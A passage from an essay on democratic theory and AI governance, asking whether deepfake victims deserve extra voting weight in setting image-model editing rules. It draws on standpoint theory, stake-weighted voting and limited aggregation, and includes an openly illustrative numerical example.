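Standpoint theory offers a different reason to listen to victims. Feminist scholars such as Dorothy Smith, Nancy Hartsock and Patricia Hill Collins argued that research should start from women's lived experience, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*. Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, divides the theory into three theses:

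- situated knowledge: what people know depends partly on their social position;
- epistemic privilege: a disadvantaged position can make some things easier to know;
- achievement: people don't gain this advantage automatically, but have to work for it.

The theory is most convincing when it is applied to how a harm happens and what it does to people. A woman who has tried to get a fake nude removed may know how quickly copies reappear, which a developer who has never filed a report could easily overlook.

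The achievement thesis matters because victims can be wrong about their own situation. A woman may believe that a deepfake of her is her own fault because she posted holiday photos. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, argues that standpoint theory was never meant to accept such beliefs uncritically, because prevailing ideas can distort them. Victims who compare their cases may learn more than they would alone.

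Knowledge doesn't by itself justify a larger vote, though. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject the idea because knowing more gives nobody a right to decide for others. They think experts should influence decisions by persuading voters with good reasons. The same reasoning applies to victims' knowledge, so standpoint theory supports hearing victims, but justifying extra votes for them also requires the argument about stakes.

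### Small conveniences and grave injuries

Counting everyone's vote equally can let many people's slight preferences outweigh serious harm to a few, as with the pooled ratings of the cruel poem. Weighting votes by how much each person has at stake reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If having your photo undressed by an image model is 1,000 times as bad as losing a convenient feature, 1,001 inconvenienced users still outvote one victim.

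Some philosophers think that no number of trivial losses should outweigh a grave one. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) asks whether a health service should save one young adult's life or spare a number of other people a lesser harm. He thinks preventing enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving the life, but preventing any number of mild headaches could not.

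His test is whether a person who is as self-interested as morality allows could put their own claim before the stranger's. Someone could do so to avoid paraplegia, but not to avoid a headache. By the same test, a user couldn't insist on one-click background changes if they led to a stranger's humiliation, so the user's claim wouldn't count, though a photographer's claim to her livelihood might.

In an online survey that Voorhoeve cites, 64% of 532 respondents gave the same pair of answers as he does. Most were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the result may not reflect what the public thinks.

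Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, replies that we already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives, yet most people don't think the government is obliged to impose one. Norcross points out that some of the dead are children or pedestrians, not only drivers who accept the risk and benefit from the roads.

Joe Horton found that, on some versions of views like Voorhoeve's, a losing side can overtake the winning side even though the claims added to it are fewer and weaker than those added to its rival. Hart, who describes this finding in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, doesn't think the problem is fatal. But a regulator who wanted to ignore trivial claims would still have to decide which ones were trivial.

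### Objections to extra weight

Many people would object that citizens should have equal power, and Marmor argues in *Authority, Equality and Democracy* that fairness requires it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that equal votes are disrespectful when stakes are very unequal. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, adds that majority rule leaves persistent minorities with less power. This applies more to an ethnic minority that keeps losing votes on policing than to deepfake victims, who already have most of the public on their side.

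In 2014, Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca suggested a compromise in which everyone would get the same total voting power and divide it among the decisions that affect them. A woman who feared deepfakes could use most of hers on image rules. But a Black woman on a low income might also need a say on facial recognition and automated benefits, and would have less voting power for each decision.

The equality objection is strongest against giving victims extra weight in elections. Nobody outside a company currently has an equal vote on its model's rules, so giving victims extra weight in setting those rules wouldn't take a vote away from anyone.

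Measuring stakes is a harder problem. If money counted as a stake, an investor in an AI company could outvote a classroom of schoolgirls. Angell and Huseby accept that wealth would sometimes bring extra votes under their scheme. They reply that other interests count too, and that protecting people's control over their lives matters more for those who have little of it. Whoever calculated the weight of each person's vote would still have a great deal of power.

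Past victims also aren't always the people with the most at stake. If a woman's picture is already circulating, a rule against new edits may come too late for her, while someone who has never been a target could be next. Basing the weights on direct victimisation would miss people who haven't yet been targeted, and basing them on gender would miss the many men who report being targets.

Weighting votes by personal stake could even leave victims with less support. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that the principle excludes people as well as including them. Many of the men who want undressing images made illegal probably have little personal stake, so their votes would count for less.

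A recent harm may also distort a victim's sense of how common it is. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1973 that people judge frequency partly by how easily examples come to mind. Most participants thought K was more often the first letter of an English word than the third, although the reverse is true. Someone recently targeted by a deepfake might also overestimate how common deepfakes are, but people with no experience of them may underestimate it, since many stay secret. A developer could ask victims what the harm is like and use surveys or police records to estimate how often it happens.

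Victims disagree with one another too, as their advocates did over the removal process in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Weighted voting can accommodate this, because a stake determines only how much a person's vote counts, and victims can still vote different ways. Disagreement is a bigger problem if one person has to speak for all victims.

Finally, restrictions can hurt people nobody can identify, such as a patient who would have used an edited photograph to prepare for facial surgery. Norcross argues that unidentified victims matter as much as identified ones, and the same must be true of people who unknowingly lose a benefit. They have a stake, so a fair system of weights would include them. But they can't campaign for something they don't know they are missing. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose trustees for people who can't represent themselves, such as future generations, and a trustee could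 also represent those who unknowingly miss out. Companies will speak for some of them, but mainly for potential customers.

### Should an image model refuse to edit photographs of people?

Suppose a developer is deciding whether its image model should refuse to edit any photograph of a real person. xAI's limits on Grok were narrower. According to the German broadcaster DW, they covered only revealing clothing, and xAI blocked generating such images only where they are illegal.

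Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare skin condition, found that an AI edit of a workplace photograph had smoothed away the signs of it, according to Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026). A rule about clothing wouldn't have helped her. Refusing every edit would have protected her, but it would also stop people from brightening their own holiday pictures.

The next table divides 1,000 people into four groups. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

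| Group | People | Preference | Stake per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would lose a convenience, such as brightening a holiday photo | 690 | Allow edits | 1 |
| Would lose something important, such as the only way to restore a dead mother's picture | 30 | Allow edits | 10 |
| Rarely edit pictures and worry about misuse | 250 | Refuse edits | 2 |
| Would become targets of a damaging edit | 30 | Refuse edits | 40 |

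The result depends on how the developer counts them.

| Method | For refusing | For allowing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 280 | 720 | The model edits photographs of anyone |
| Stake-weighted votes | 1,700 | 990 | The model refuses every edit |
| Veto for each person depicted | No vote | No vote | The model edits a photograph only if the people in it agree |

The weighted result is sensitive to the targets' stake, s. Refusing wins only if

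250 × 2 + 30 × s > 990,

so s must be above about 16. Someone who thought a damaging edit was ten times as bad as losing a convenience would reach the opposite result from someone who thought it was 40 times as bad.

The calculation also assumes that the 30 targets know who they are. If all 1,000 people faced the same risk, each person's expected loss would be 30 × 40 / 1,000, or 1.2, slightly more than the convenience is worth to an ordinary user. Most people would then have reason to choose refusal even with equal votes. Extra weight therefore matters most when the risk falls mainly on people who know they face it.

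A third option, refusing only sexual edits, changes the outcome. It would protect 25 of the 30 targets and halve the worried group's loss, and ordinary users would lose nothing. This narrower rule beats a complete refusal by 720 to 255 with equal votes and by 990 to 450 with weighted votes. It also beats allowing everything under both methods. In this example, having better options matters more than how the votes are weighted.

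The narrower rule still leaves five people unprotected, possibly including someone like Morgan. If the developer ignored stakes of 1 or 2 as trivial, those five would have a combined stake of 200, against 300 for the people who rely on edits. If the developer also ignored stakes of 10, the five would win and the model would refuse everything.

The idea that people should control matters in which only they have a stake doesn't always support a personal veto, because others often have a stake in a picture too. A politician could block a satirical picture, and a violent ex-husband could stop a woman from removing him from her family photographs. The developer would also need to know who was in each picture, which might require face recognition. If any depicted person could veto the rule for everyone, people who edit selfies would block a rule that refused edits and likely targets would block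 one that allowed them, so the existing rule would stay in place.

How much say the people depicted have also depends on what happens if they do nothing, because an opt-out protects only those who know that a feature exists. In July 2026, Meta let people generate images by mentioning a public Instagram account. Meta said it had meant to give account holders control, but the Australian MP Allegra Spender objected that they were included automatically, according to AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026). *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* (Lindsay, 2026) reports that Meta withdrew the feature within days, after protests from users, the talent agency CAA and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

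### Having a voice without a larger vote

Voting is only one way to influence a decision. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) also counts speaking at a public meeting and rules that require decision-makers to consider how a decision affects people's interests. These weaker forms of influence avoid some of the objections to extra votes.

| Form of voice | Objections it avoids | Objections that remain |
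|---|---|---|
| Testimony | Equal citizenship; measuring stakes; disagreement, if several victims speak | A vivid case can make a harm seem more common; people who would lose from a restriction may be absent |
| Consultation | Equal citizenship; measuring stakes; disagreement, if the organisers report it | Distorted estimates, unless the organisers also collect data; unseen losers, unless they seek them out |
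| Right of appeal | Equal citizenship, if everyone has the right; distorted estimates; disagreement, since each person appeals only about their own case | Someone must still judge how serious each case is; people who don't know about an edit or a lost benefit can't appeal |
| Seat on a review body | Calculating a stake for every person | Equal citizenship, if the body's decisions are binding; distorted estimates; disagreement over who represents victims; unseen losers, unless they have a seat too |

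A company can hear testimony and consult people, then change nothing. Requiring it to publish its reasons for rejecting a proposal would make proposals harder to ignore, without giving anyone an extra vote.

A right of appeal gives people more power over their own cases. Morgan could ask for the altered picture to come down, and a daughter could challenge a refusal to restore her mother's photograph. But appeals come after the harm, so they are little help to someone whose fake nude has already reached her whole school.

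A seat on a review body lets victims influence a rule before it takes effect. A developer could draw several members by lot from victims who volunteer, and replace them every year, to avoid relying on one campaigner. It could also give a seat to a trustee for people who would be worse off if the AI refused their requests, with the same right as the victims to see the evidence and propose narrower rules.
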